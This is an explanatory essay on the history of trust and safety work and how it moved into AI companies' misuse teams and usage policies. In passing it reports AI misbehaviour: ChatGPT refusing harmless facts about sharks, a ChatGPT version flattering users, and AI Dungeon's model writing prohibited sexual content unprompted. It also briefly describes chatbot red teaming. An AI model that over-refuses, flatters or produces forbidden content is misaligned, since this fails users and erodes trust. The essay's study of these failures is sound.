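# Trust and safety teams inside AI companies: their methods, and how they differ from safety engineers, security staff and catastrophic-risk teams

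## What is trust and safety, and where did it come from?

Trust and safety is the profession that deals with people using a digital service to cause harm. Its members write rules for users, look for abuse, decide what to do about it, and argue for product changes that would make abuse harder. The work took shape at auction sites, video sites and social networks from the late 1990s onward. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic later hired people from the profession to write rules for their own customers, watch for misuse of their models and ban the people responsible.

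*Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, the 2021 editorial by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues that launched the field's academic journal, defined trust and safety as the study of online abuse that does people real harm, with the abusers "often using products the way they are designed to work". Its example is someone using a messaging app to send a threat against the recipient's family. The app delivers the message as its engineers intended, so there is no bug to fix. The word "often" is needed because trust and safety teams also pursue account thieves and phishing gangs, who do break into accounts.

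Trust and safety is broader than content moderation, though outsiders tend to equate the two. Content moderation means deciding whether particular material breaks a service's rules and acting on the decision. *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety* (Cai, Macgillivray and colleagues, 2020) also includes people who tackle financial fraud, people who answer requests from the police, and engineers who automate the rules. Most people in the profession are not moderators, according to *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026). Some of them never judge a post. In the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Ravi Iyer, who used to work on moderation data at Meta, gives examples of design work, such as capping how many people a new account can contact or making accounts private by default.

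In Techdirt's *A Natural History Of Trust & Safety*, Alex Feerst distinguishes trust and safety from the help desk and cybersecurity by the complaints a start-up receives. A user who cannot log in needs the help desk. A user whose account was stolen by someone who tricked the phone company needs the cybersecurity staff. Trust and safety handles the user whose address was posted online with a sarcastic request not to send pizza, and who then had 700 pizzas delivered and a SWAT team sent to their home.

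### From bulletin boards to rulebooks

The first moderators were volunteers. *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future* (Sullivan, 2023) begins the history on the bulletin boards and mailing lists of the pre-commercial internet, where hobbyists and researchers settled questions of conduct among themselves. Website owners later deleted comments and blocked spammers by hand, often without published rules or a way to appeal. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, the field's membership body, says in *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* that almost no technology company had a team for this work before the early 2000s.

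In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its boards and so resembled a publisher. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford course, describes the resulting dilemma: a service could moderate and be held liable for whatever it missed, or it could leave everything up. Congress removed this dilemma in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which largely frees online services from liability for what their users post and for what the services take down in good faith. Its protection excludes federal crimes, copyright and, since 2018, sex trafficking. American companies therefore made most decisions about harassment or gore under their own rules, and they needed people to write those rules.

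The phrase "trust and safety" came from commerce. eBay's customers were sending money to strangers, and in 1999 the company announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" that offered customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has the goods. Three years later, eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that tried to spot fraud before the money moved. Cryst and colleagues explain that "trust" meant trust among eBay's users and between them and the company, while "safety" meant keeping users safe. Other early teams spent their time on scams, phishing, spam and malware, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*.

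Video sites and social networks brought harder material. In mid-2006 YouTube had sixty people reviewing everything that users flagged. Ten of them formed the Safety, Quality, and User Advocacy Department, or SQUAD, which worked around the clock from a single page of bullet points. Type Investigations (2016) reported that the question "Can I share this video with my family?" guided the team. By that autumn YouTube's lawyer and its heads of policy and support had turned the team's experience into a booklet of about six pages. In an October blog post, YouTube (2006) introduced the SQUAD to users and wrote that its number one job was to keep the site safe "so that it can continue to exist".

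Facebook developed in the same way on a larger scale. Its early moderators had about a page of guidance listing things to delete, including Hitler and naked people. For anything not on the list, they relied on gut feeling. In 2009 Dave Willner, a member of the small moderation team, drafted a replacement of roughly 15,000 words. He wanted any two reviewers to reach the same decision about the same photograph, so the draft described things a reviewer could see and avoided words that called for a value judgment. Willner's example was that reviewers can consistently delete pictures of orange hats but not pictures of ugly clothes.

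Facebook opened an office in Dublin in January 2009 and began outsourcing moderation to contractors; a team in Hyderabad followed. Until then, most of the moderators had worked in Palo Alto and had much the same background as the American college students who used the site. Reviewers in three countries could not rely on a shared sense of what was offensive, so they needed detailed rules. (Willner thought even forty American students would have disagreed about what counts as racist.) By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work (Citron and Waldman, 2026, *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*). The contractors' working conditions also became a scandal, as researchers documented low pay, quotas and psychological harm from the material.

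Twitter resisted moderating content longer than the other large platforms. It promised not to police what users posted except in limited circumstances, and it developed no internal process for reviewing and removing posts. In 2014, anonymous users threatened women in the video game industry with rape and death in a campaign known as GamerGate, and Twitter received much of the blame. In 2015, the company banned revenge porn and the promotion of violence against people on grounds such as race or religion.

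### The crises of the 2010s

For most of this period, reviewers waited for users to complain. This first changed substantially with terrorism. By February 2016, Facebook had dedicated teams searching for posts and profiles linked to terrorist activity, and it increased the searches after attacks.

The 2016 American presidential election helped set trust and safety apart from neighbouring fields. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, came from information security and had expected the job to be about hackers. In September 2017, after a six-month investigation, Facebook announced under Stamos's name that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, had run hundreds of fake accounts and spent about $100,000 on advertisements. Although hacking played a part elsewhere in the Russian campaign, Stamos and colleagues stress that the Russians hacked nothing on Facebook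 itself. They posed as Americans and used features open to everyone to gather followers into groups around political quarrels, so a security team guarding against break-ins had no obvious reason to notice.

The consequences were far worse in Myanmar. Starting in August 2017, the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. United Nations investigators reported the following year that hatred of the Rohingya had spread on Facebook and that the company had been slow to respond. The case fits a general complaint in the Stanford textbook that platforms put most of their effort into the languages their executives speak and the countries where bad press would hurt them, though most of their users live elsewhere.

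The large companies responded by building up policy and moderation teams, covering more languages, hiring specialists in particular kinds of abuse and investing in automated detection. Commentators differ on how much credit they deserve. Citron and Waldman argue that the practices grew out of corporate self-interest. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, a commentary on their article, puts more weight on politics, crediting many of the field's main achievements to public pressure and the threat of regulation more than to regulation itself. The two accounts are compatible, because pressure works on a company by making abuse bad for its business. Both imply, awkwardly for the profession, that its budget depends on continued complaints from outside the company.

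Through these years, companies mostly worked out the same problems separately and in private. In February 2018, Santa Clara University's law school held a conference on moderation at scale, where staff from Google, Facebook, Reddit and Pinterest described their operations in public. Three more such conferences followed by the end of 2019. They led to the Trust & Safety Professional Association, which opened in June 2020 with backing from Facebook, Google, Twitter, Airbnb and others, and promised its members training, a job board and help with resilience. A sister foundation for research started with $2 million from Cognizant, a contractor that had supplied Facebook with moderators. The Journal of Online Trust and Safety followed in 2021, and an annual research conference at Stanford began soon after. The association now has more than two thousand members, and in 2025 an international standard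 adopted the term "trust and safety". Layoffs shrank the teams from late 2022, as Tech Policy Press described, but the institutions survived. The Journal of Online Trust and Safety (2026) published that year's conference proceedings in September.

### One video through the routine

A 2007 case at YouTube shows every step of basic moderation. The company had a rule against graphic violence, and its reviewers checked videos that users flagged. They removed an untitled video of Egyptian police beating a man. Journalists and protesters then told the company that the uploader, Wael Abbas, was a human rights activist who had posted the video as evidence of police abuse. Nicole Wong, the Google lawyer who oversaw such decisions, restored it and then had to write another exception to the violence rule.

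Platforms have since built systems for each of those steps. Flags come from both users and software. By the mid-2010s Facebook's users were reporting more than a million items a day, most of which broke no rule; many reports came out of private quarrels. To detect known images of child sexual abuse, software turns each picture grey, lays a grid over it and gives every square a number. Together the numbers form a signature that survives small alterations, so a platform can recognise an uploaded copy before it is published. New material has no signature to match, so companies use classifiers, which are models that sort text, images or conversations into categories such as allowed and prohibited. Classifiers produce false positives, when they flag something harmless, and false negatives, when they miss a breach.

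Flagged items go into queues, and a reviewer checks each one against internal guidelines that are much more detailed than the public rules. The company's response to a breach is called enforcement. The company can remove the item or ban the user, or it can take a milder step, such as attaching a warning label, showing the post to fewer people or switching off one feature for that user. If the user appeals, someone reviews the decision. At well-run companies, a manager also rechecks a random sample of decisions, including decisions to take no action.

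The reviewer of the Abbas video correctly applied the existing rule, but the rule was wrong. More careful reviewing would not have fixed that, which is why revising the rules is part of the routine work.

Some reports can't be resolved by judging a single post. In their textbook, Stamos and colleagues invent a video app, SnickSnack, to show how the parts of a large team work together. A manager who is rechecking decisions notices a dozen apparently unrelated accounts posting videos of children dancing, all with the same phrases and similar backgrounds. No single video breaks a rule. An investigator traces the accounts to one phone, gets permission to read their private messages, and discovers somebody offering access to the children for money. A company lawyer reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as American law requires, and alerts the FBI, which returns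 with a warrant. The investigator shuts the accounts down and preserves the evidence. The team then rewrites its guidelines so that reviewers will catch such videos sooner, and improves its detection of fake accounts. Practitioners call this kind of investigation threat intelligence. It aims to establish who is behind organised abuse, how they work and what they achieve. Stamos and colleagues acknowledge that real teams often fall short of this example.

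### The neighbouring kinds of work

Safety engineering is the discipline of preventing accidents by analysing hazards and designing systems to fail safely. In a passenger lift, for example, springs press the brakes shut and electric power holds them open, so a power cut stops the car where it is. The engineer who chose this design was planning for worn parts and power failures, which can cause accidents without anyone intending harm.

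Information security protects systems and data from adversaries who seek unauthorised access, change or disruption. A typical case is a thief who guesses a password and reads somebody else's email. Stamos and colleagues distinguish information security from trust and safety because the thief gets past a control that the designers put there on purpose, while the sender of a threatening message does not.

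Catastrophic-risk teams are the newest of the four and work mainly at AI developers. They assess whether a model could contribute to mass harm or escape human control, and what protections that would require. Before a release, they might test whether the model gives someone with no training in biology real help towards making a biological weapon. This is an example of misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. They also worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that neither its developers nor its users intended.

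Each of these groups has, to some degree, a professional culture, meaning shared training, methods, measures of success and loyalties. In trust and safety, shared training is the weakest of these, and the field requires no degree or licence. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 practitioners in 2023 and 2024, most of them current or former managers and directors. Of the 27 who mentioned what they had studied, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, and only five computer science. Many of the more experienced practitioners had entered the field by accident.

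Trust and safety teams use the standard methods of content moderation, but they agree less on how to measure success. Many teams began inside customer support and inherited its measures, such as how quickly staff answer a ticket, which are a poor guide to how much abuse there is. A better measure is prevalence, the share of all activity on a service that is harmful or breaks a rule. Iyer objects that companies can lower prevalence because they write the definition of what counts. The comment "Nice sweater", for example, breaks no bullying policy, and only the recipient knows whether it was meant kindly. Iyer would rather survey users about whether anyone has bullied them.

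The evidence conflicts on whether trust and safety staff are loyal mainly to their employers or to users. Denyer Willis, who interviewed 64 practitioners and observed a cross-company group, concluded in 2023 that they are oriented mainly towards protecting their employers. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described a wish to protect users. Their account calls for some caution, because people tend to describe their own motives favourably and Shulruff and Menking recruited them through professional events and personal referrals. But staff can hold both loyalties. The SQUAD professed both in one sentence in 2006, when it promised to keep YouTube safe so that YouTube could go on existing.

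## How did trust and safety work enter AI companies?

AI companies had little need for trust and safety staff before they let outsiders use their models. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 over concerns about malicious uses, an approach that OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes as "outsized caution". In June 2020 it began giving outside developers access to a much stronger successor, GPT-3. It then had to decide which customers to accept and what they could build.

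### Vetting the customers

OpenAI provided GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets a developer's software send text to the model and get a continuation back. The people using the developer's product never dealt with OpenAI, so the first controls applied to developers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company started with a small private group, reviewed the uses that developers proposed, and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI also made most developers run its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content.

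Social networks had let anyone post and dealt with complaints later. Approving uses in advance adds an earlier check, but a limited one, because the reviewer sees only a developer's description of the product, before its users have typed anything.

The game AI Dungeon, launched in December 2019 by the Utah start-up Latitude, exposed this weakness. Players type what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, exempted it from the filters and praised the game in its marketing. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system detected players whose input led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI instructed Latitude to act immediately.

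Latitude gives a different account of how this began. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, it writes that it became aware of such stories among those players had published and reported them to OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit them. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that the stories already violated OpenAI's terms. If Latitude is right, OpenAI had been vetting customers for most of a year without a clear rule on the least controversial prohibition in the field. That is plausible, because OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slower to deal with some misuse where it lacked a clear policy, though it didn't name a case.

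Latitude had to decide quickly whether to use OpenAI's filters, which also blocked adult sex and fantasy violence, or build its own. It built its own and began testing them on 26 April without telling players. The filters flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and the software banned some players by mistake. Latitude's staff also read players' stories, including private ones, which the company says it had to do to stay within OpenAI's policy. Players protested. One of them, who had found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, analysed 188,000 stories and found sexually explicit words in 31 per cent, so even a slightly crude filter was going to flag many people who were writing about adults.

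One of the errors was that Latitude banned players for sentences the software had written. Players discovered that the text Latitude had used to adapt the model contained unsafe material, and Latitude later concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from some. As a result, the game sometimes wrote the forbidden scenes unprompted. Social networks had no real equivalent of this error. Facebook's moderators, for example, could usually assume that the account holder had chosen to post the content.

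In late May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the forum 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* attributes the leak to a contractor who was labelling data to help OpenAI detect sexual text about children. Latitude says it had not known that OpenAI was passing on players' stories.

OpenAI and Latitude settled the matter in August 2021. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, requests that set off OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own, slower models so that the player could carry on. Latitude also stopped reading stories by hand. Under its later rules, AI Dungeon does not moderate unpublished single-player stories. It restricts what the model will write, and players face no penalty for reaching that limit. A social network can't do this because its users write the posts, and it can't control what they write.

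### What OpenAI expected and what it found

OpenAI published its lessons in March 2022. It had focused especially on influence operations, in which organised groups use deceptive messages to sway public opinion. Earlier operations had employed people to write long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of text that customers could generate. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts that amplify misleading material could be the greater risk.

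By that time the company had caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. The examples it gave were role-play of racist fantasies and spam for dubious medical products. Early platform teams had also dealt with spam.

It is hard to know how far to generalise from this. The finding that other abuse was common is fairly credible, because OpenAI had at first pointed its detection at the risks it expected and came across the other abuse by accident. But the paper doesn't establish that influence operations were rare. OpenAI gave no breakdown by type and could count only the people it caught, and a spammer who needs thousands of advertisements is easier to notice than a propagandist who needs a few good posts and is trying to hide.

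OpenAI said that academic test sets often failed to reflect the abuse it saw in practice, so it built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. Its internal studies of the models' social impact "often raised more questions than answers". The company was considering whether to share statistics on safety incidents. In June 2022, its *Best practices for deploying language models* recommended that developers publish what they learn about misuse. Without such publication, each developer knew only about the abuse it had found among its own customers.

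OpenAI had meanwhile dropped its waitlist, explaining that it was more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Anyone in a supported country could now sign up, so the company faced much the same problem as a platform, which has to find abuse among a large number of strangers after giving them access.

### Hiring from the platforms

OpenAI's first head of trust and safety was Dave Willner, who had drafted Facebook's long rulebook in 2009. He left Facebook in 2013, built Airbnb's community policy team from 2015, then left Airbnb in 2021 and became a consultant to OpenAI, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He started the permanent job in February 2022, according to NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down*.

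The public record of what the team did for particular launches is thin, and much of it comes from the team. The Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who do this work at technology companies, interviewed Willner and a colleague, Todor Markov, in 2023. Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* reports that on the day OpenAI launched its image generator DALL-E 2, somebody had to moderate it so that it would not show penises. Sahar Massachi, the institute's co-founder, came away convinced that this was ordinary platform work, with trade-offs and users who adapt to get around restrictions. Unlike Willner, Markov was a deep learning researcher with a degree in statistics, and Integrity Institute's *GPT4* credits him with building moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

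ChatGPT made the opposite kind of error when it launched in November 2022. In a Harvard talk, *Moderating AI and moderating with AI*, Willner (2024) recalled that the chatbot refused to give facts about sharks. OpenAI had trained it not to help with violence or describe it graphically, and its refusals extended to animals that bite. This was a false positive like the eight-year-old laptop, but it came from the model's training, so nobody could fix it by editing a list of words.

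Willner argued that training a model also involves a moderator's task. Companies train a model to behave well by giving it examples of good responses, and somebody has to sort the good responses from the bad. People are worse at this than they expect. At Facebook, twelve full-time employees with a year's experience sorted images of child sexual abuse into categories without conferring, and they agreed about 40 per cent of the time.

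OpenAI's staff got early access to GPT-4 in August 2022 and tried it on this problem. Within a week or two, Willner and a few engineers had the model sorting material according to a written policy, and its decisions matched Willner's more than 90 per cent of the time. Agreement with the head of the department doesn't prove that the decisions were right, but consistency mattered because the twelve people at Facebook had failed for lack of it. The test also suggests that the platforms' skill in writing rules had carried over, since the model needed rules as explicit as the ones Willner had written for Facebook's reviewers.

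Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, had changed more. Testers at a social network look for ways around a filter, while chatbot testers hold long conversations in which they try to persuade or pressure the chatbot into producing something its makers trained it to refuse.

Willner resigned in July 2023, citing the job's demands on his family. OpenAI announced that it wanted a "technically-skilled lead" who would concentrate on designing and building systems, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety, Dave Willner, steps down*. This single recruitment statement is slight evidence that the company had begun to see the post as an engineering job as much as a policy one. Willner took the new technique back to the older field as a co-founder of Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content, according to Berkman Klein Center's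 *David Willner*.

Investigators moved into AI companies as well as rule-writers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, worked at Google on countering violent extremism and then built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. Because his subject changed with each job, Klein presumably brought Anthropic skill in investigation more than knowledge of one kind of abuse. Ben Nimmo, by contrast, investigated influence operations at Meta and then at OpenAI. Willner spoke in 2024 of a general movement of platform staff into AI, though a few prominent careers can't show how large it was.

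### Anthropic's Safeguards team

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to call its equivalent team Trust & Safety and now calls it Safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team similar to one at a social network, with specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They write the company's usage policy, use classifiers built on Claude to help detect breaches, and suspend or close accounts.

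Some of their remedies come directly from the platforms. Before the 2024 American election, the team and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed people to a voting information service. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the team concluded that spammers could use it to produce and distribute more spam. The team built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for individual accounts.

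The team's role in training is the larger departure from trust and safety work at Twitter, which could write and enforce rules for its users but could not train them. Safeguards staff discuss with the people who train Claude how the model should behave, and can ask for changes when tests turn up harmful responses. For conversations about self-harm, they work with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, and pass what they learn to the training team. The aim is for Claude to respond with care, since a flat refusal could leave a distressed person without help.

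Anthropic's 2025 account of the team does not say how large it is, when it began or which executive is responsible for it. This makes it difficult to tell whether the new name came with a change in authority or Anthropic simply wanted a label that covered work on the model as well as on its users.

### Google's existing departments

Google already ran large services such as YouTube and had trust and safety staff for them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic, as Willner pointed out, were start-ups that had to build this capacity. Google also had AI ethics groups, and its difficulty was combining them with its existing trust and safety staff.

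By March 2024 Google had moved 90 per cent of the Responsible Innovation Team, an ethics group, into Trust and Safety. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) takes the figure from a company spokesman's statement to Wired. In April the chief executive, Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google had moved other responsibility teams into the central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing AI. The responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind to be closer to where its models are built.

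The April changes came after Gemini, Google's flagship AI model, embarrassed the company by producing pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety while others work* (2024) reported that Google had asked members of a trust and safety group of about 250 people to stand by over a weekend to deal with Gemini's problematic outputs, while it was laying off fewer than ten of them. A group from the older profession was therefore on call for the company's newest product by then. The layoffs were too few to be strong evidence of Google's priorities.

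Albergotti thought it unwise to combine such different concerns. On this view, staff who try to prevent biological attacks should not also decide how ethnically diverse a chatbot's pictures are, because the political dispute over the pictures would damage the work of preventing attacks. Alondra Nelson, who led work on AI rights at the White House, replied that academics and company trust and safety teams had laid the foundations of AI safety and had always used the term broadly. Google's reorganisation was closer to Nelson's view, at least formally.

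### Where the teams sit in 2026

OpenAI divides trust and safety work between departments. Its Trust & Safety Operations team is part of the Support organisation, according to an OpenAI job notice that was online in March 2026. The team handles user reports, appeals, enforcement and the hardest individual cases. In the notice, OpenAI asks for at least five years' experience in trust and safety or similar work, and welcomes experience with biological or nuclear risks.

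Support staff hear from customers all day, so they should learn quickly when the company has banned someone unfairly. The danger is that they will focus too much on speed, a habit early platform teams inherited from help desks. In its notice, OpenAI does ask for programmes to check the quality and consistency of decisions, which suggests that it doesn't judge the work by speed alone. But a support department still encounters most problems after a product has reached the public.

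Another group, product policy, is responsible for the rules. In August 2025 it was part of OpenAI's strategy organisation. Brian Fuller, one of its leaders, explained the procedure to Frazier and colleagues. A team with a product idea sends the group sketches and a list of expected features. Product policy then gathers people from across the company, who list what could go wrong and propose a remedy for each risk. Once the builders have agreed to the remedies and put them in place, staff test them. If a test fails, the work goes back for another attempt.

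Fuller had never seen this process fail to work as intended. In the same interview, Frazier brought up a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so much that OpenAI had to correct it after release. Fuller answered that a company at the forefront of the technology would have to make minor adjustments along the way. The process may have worked as intended even in that case, since people can follow a procedure faithfully and still leave the important risk off the list. The group's position lets it raise objections while a design is still easy to change, but it also ties the group to the company's commercial plans. Fuller named OpenAI's long-term business goals and the regulatory environment as two overarching influences on the group's decisions.

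Anthropic keeps policy, testing and enforcement in one team, so an investigator who finds a new kind of abuse can take it to the people who write the rules without going through another department. But the same team also assesses how well its rules work, which gives outsiders more reason to want an independent check.

In August 2026 Google was preparing another reorganisation, which would move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, as DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported. The team's work overlapped with trust and safety but also went beyond it. Its members tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over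 AI safety*, which summarised reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some members feared that they would no longer know what Gemini's developers were doing or which questions to ask. Several requested transfers to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models. The staff's fears may not come true, and Google has other safeguards. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes expert reviews before AI launches, so a team outside DeepMind would not necessarily be cut off from decisions. But Pichai had moved responsible AI staff into DeepMind in 2024 so that they would be near the people building the models. Google has not publicly explained why its responsibility team no longer needed to be there two years later.

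## How did platform rulebooks shape AI usage policies?

A usage policy is an AI company's published list of what customers may and may not do with its models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who draft these policies work in or alongside trust and safety. They have borrowed many rules from the platforms, along with the platforms' way of writing them.

### What makes a rule enforceable

Reviewers can apply a platform rule reliably only if it includes a prohibited act, exceptions, examples and a penalty. Facebook's rule on nudity, which Willner discussed in the 2024 Harvard talk, was flawed in the first three. When Facebook first outsourced content review to India, its instructions listed particular things to remove, along with anything else that was sexually explicit. Reviewers removed photographs of people kissing and holding hands. They were following the rule as they understood it, but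 it defined the prohibited act too vaguely and its examples didn't show where the prohibition ended.

Exceptions were harder still. The difficulty with breastfeeding photographs was getting every reviewer to agree on when a picture of a bare breast and a baby counted as breastfeeding. Willner thought the question of whether mothers should be able to post them was not very interesting. It seemed just as obvious that Facebook should allow the Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, but reviewers had to know about the prize already, because they couldn't tell from the image.

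Facebook could not solve this by writing longer rules. Willner put the practical limit for a policy at five or six pages, because a reviewer who makes a thousand decisions a day can't consult a hundred pages on hate speech. Most reviewers read the rules once, remember a rough version and go on applying it after the rules have changed.

The penalty was the easy part. Facebook could delete the photograph and, if the user kept posting such things, close the account.

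### When the company's own model writes the content

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a counterpart section headed "Do Not Generate Sexually Explicit Content". It prohibits depicting or requesting sex acts, producing content about fetishes or fantasies, depicting or promoting incest or bestiality, and engaging in erotic chats. Anthropic has kept the platforms' practice of naming acts that two reviewers could both recognise. A single set of penalties, ranging from a warning to loss of access, covers the whole policy.

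Facebook's rule covered posting content, while Anthropic's also covers requesting it, so a user can break Anthropic's rule even if Claude refuses and no explicit content is produced. Anthropic's ban on erotic chats has no close equivalent in Facebook's rule because Facebook did not take part in its users' conversations.

The exceptions are gone from this section too. Anthropic has less need of some of them because it usually isn't deciding whether to remove a user's photograph. Others have probably moved into the model's training. For example, a ban on depicting sexual intercourse, read literally, covers a love scene in a novel. A platform would add an exception and an example to its rules. Anthropic can train Claude to judge how explicit to be, and Claude can offer a milder scene, whereas a Facebook reviewer could not alter a photograph. The disadvantage is that a novelist can't tell from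 the policy how explicit a scene may be.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic does write exceptions as platforms do. The rule against breaking into computer systems exempts testing with the owner's permission, and a rule against impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. Anthropic also tells users that a response blocked by its software does not by itself mean they broke a rule. That distinction would have helped AI Dungeon's players, some of whom lost their accounts over sentences the software had written.

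### What developers prohibited in 2024

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies that 30 developers, 19 of them American, had in place by April 2024. Twelve of the developers released the weights of their main model, the file of numbers that lets anyone run it. Klyman listed every use that any developer prohibited and recorded which developers named each one.

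The list came to 127 uses. Anthropic named 69 of them, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the start-up Writer 14. Misinformation and harassment were the most common, with 26 developers naming each. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children followed, with 21 each. Only nine developers named political content, eight named medical advice, seven named weapons and seven named surveillance.

The top of the list resembles a social network's rulebook, but this is weak evidence that developers copied from platforms, because anyone writing rules for a machine that produces text would think of harassment. The low counts may also understate how many developers banned a use, because Klyman recorded a use only where the wording was nearly identical. A developer that banned all illegal activity without mentioning weapons would not count towards the seven, and the nine developers not recorded as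 banning child abuse did not necessarily permit it.

Klyman also found that developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely explained how they enforced their policies. Some used the policies to keep out competitors or particular industries. The policies were hard to enforce, and strict enforcement could shut out researchers who test models for faults. The concern about researchers still applies, because OpenAI currently prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic forbids users to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation.

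Developers that release their models' weights can write the same prohibitions into a copyright licence. More than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used the licence for Meta's Llama 2. But the prohibitions are harder to enforce, because a person who runs the model on their own computer has no account for Meta to suspend.

Governments had begun to regulate usage policies by then. Klyman reports that the European Union's AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies, though not to enforce them. China went further and required providers to act against illegal use with warnings, restrictions or suspension.

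### OpenAI's rules from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's rules began as guidance to developers on which products it was likely to approve, rather than as a platform rulebook. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. It added content guidelines in November 2021. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. In February 2023 it merged its product and content rules into one policy.

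This sequence suggests a practical reason why AI usage policies resemble platform rulebooks. A company that inspects every product can write its rules about products, but once it gives people access without inspection, it needs rules about conduct that cover whatever they do. Social networks had been writing such rules for years.

In October 2025 OpenAI adopted one set of rules for all its products. The revision that took effect on 20 November 2026 keeps much of that text. Its opening prohibitions, from threats and harassment to weapons and illicit goods, match OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) word for word. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifying or incorporating existing requirements.

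The 2026 policy also reworded the rule on licensed advice, a change that the summary doesn't list separately. The 2025 version, as quoted by Practice Source, a site about legal practice, prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. On a broad reading, that covered a person asking ChatGPT about their own tenancy dispute. The 2026 rule applies to "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. It also forbids users to claim that the AI itself holds a professional credential. The rule on advice now prohibits something a business does, which is easier to identify and much closer to the harm that licensing laws address.

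The longest addition concerns rival models. OpenAI now explicitly bars customers from using its models' output to train substitutes for them, whether as training text, as scores or to filter data. The ban also covers anyone who prepares the material for another company. OpenAI's stated reason is that training on a model's output can pass on its abilities without its safeguards. That is a real concern, but the rule also protects OpenAI's business. Klyman found in 2024 that some developers' restrictions protected their businesses in this way.

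OpenAI has also kept or restored prior approval for some customers. Customers need its approval for uses in national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. OpenAI may also exempt chosen partners from other rules for a particular use, under set conditions. These exemptions depend on who the customer is, whereas Facebook's exception for breastfeeding photographs applied no matter who posted them. Judging by customer makes sense where the same answer can help one customer protect people and another harm them, but it means outsiders can't tell from the published policy what every customer may do.

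### Anthropic's revision of November 2026

Anthropic announced the latest revision of its usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the yearly revisions to changes in its models' abilities and feedback from customers. The latest revision also draws on misuse its investigators found. State media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and it gathered those prohibitions into a new section on deceptive campaigns.

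The new section contains the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior", Facebook's term for networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them. Anthropic needs a wider rule than Facebook did because Facebook could watch the accounts post, while Anthropic may see only a request for forty product reviews, which could be meant for fake customers or for testing a shop's software. Anthropic therefore prohibits running such campaigns, building tools for them, and selling them as a service. It also bans a newer tactic, planting misleading sources where search engines and AI systems will find and repeat them.

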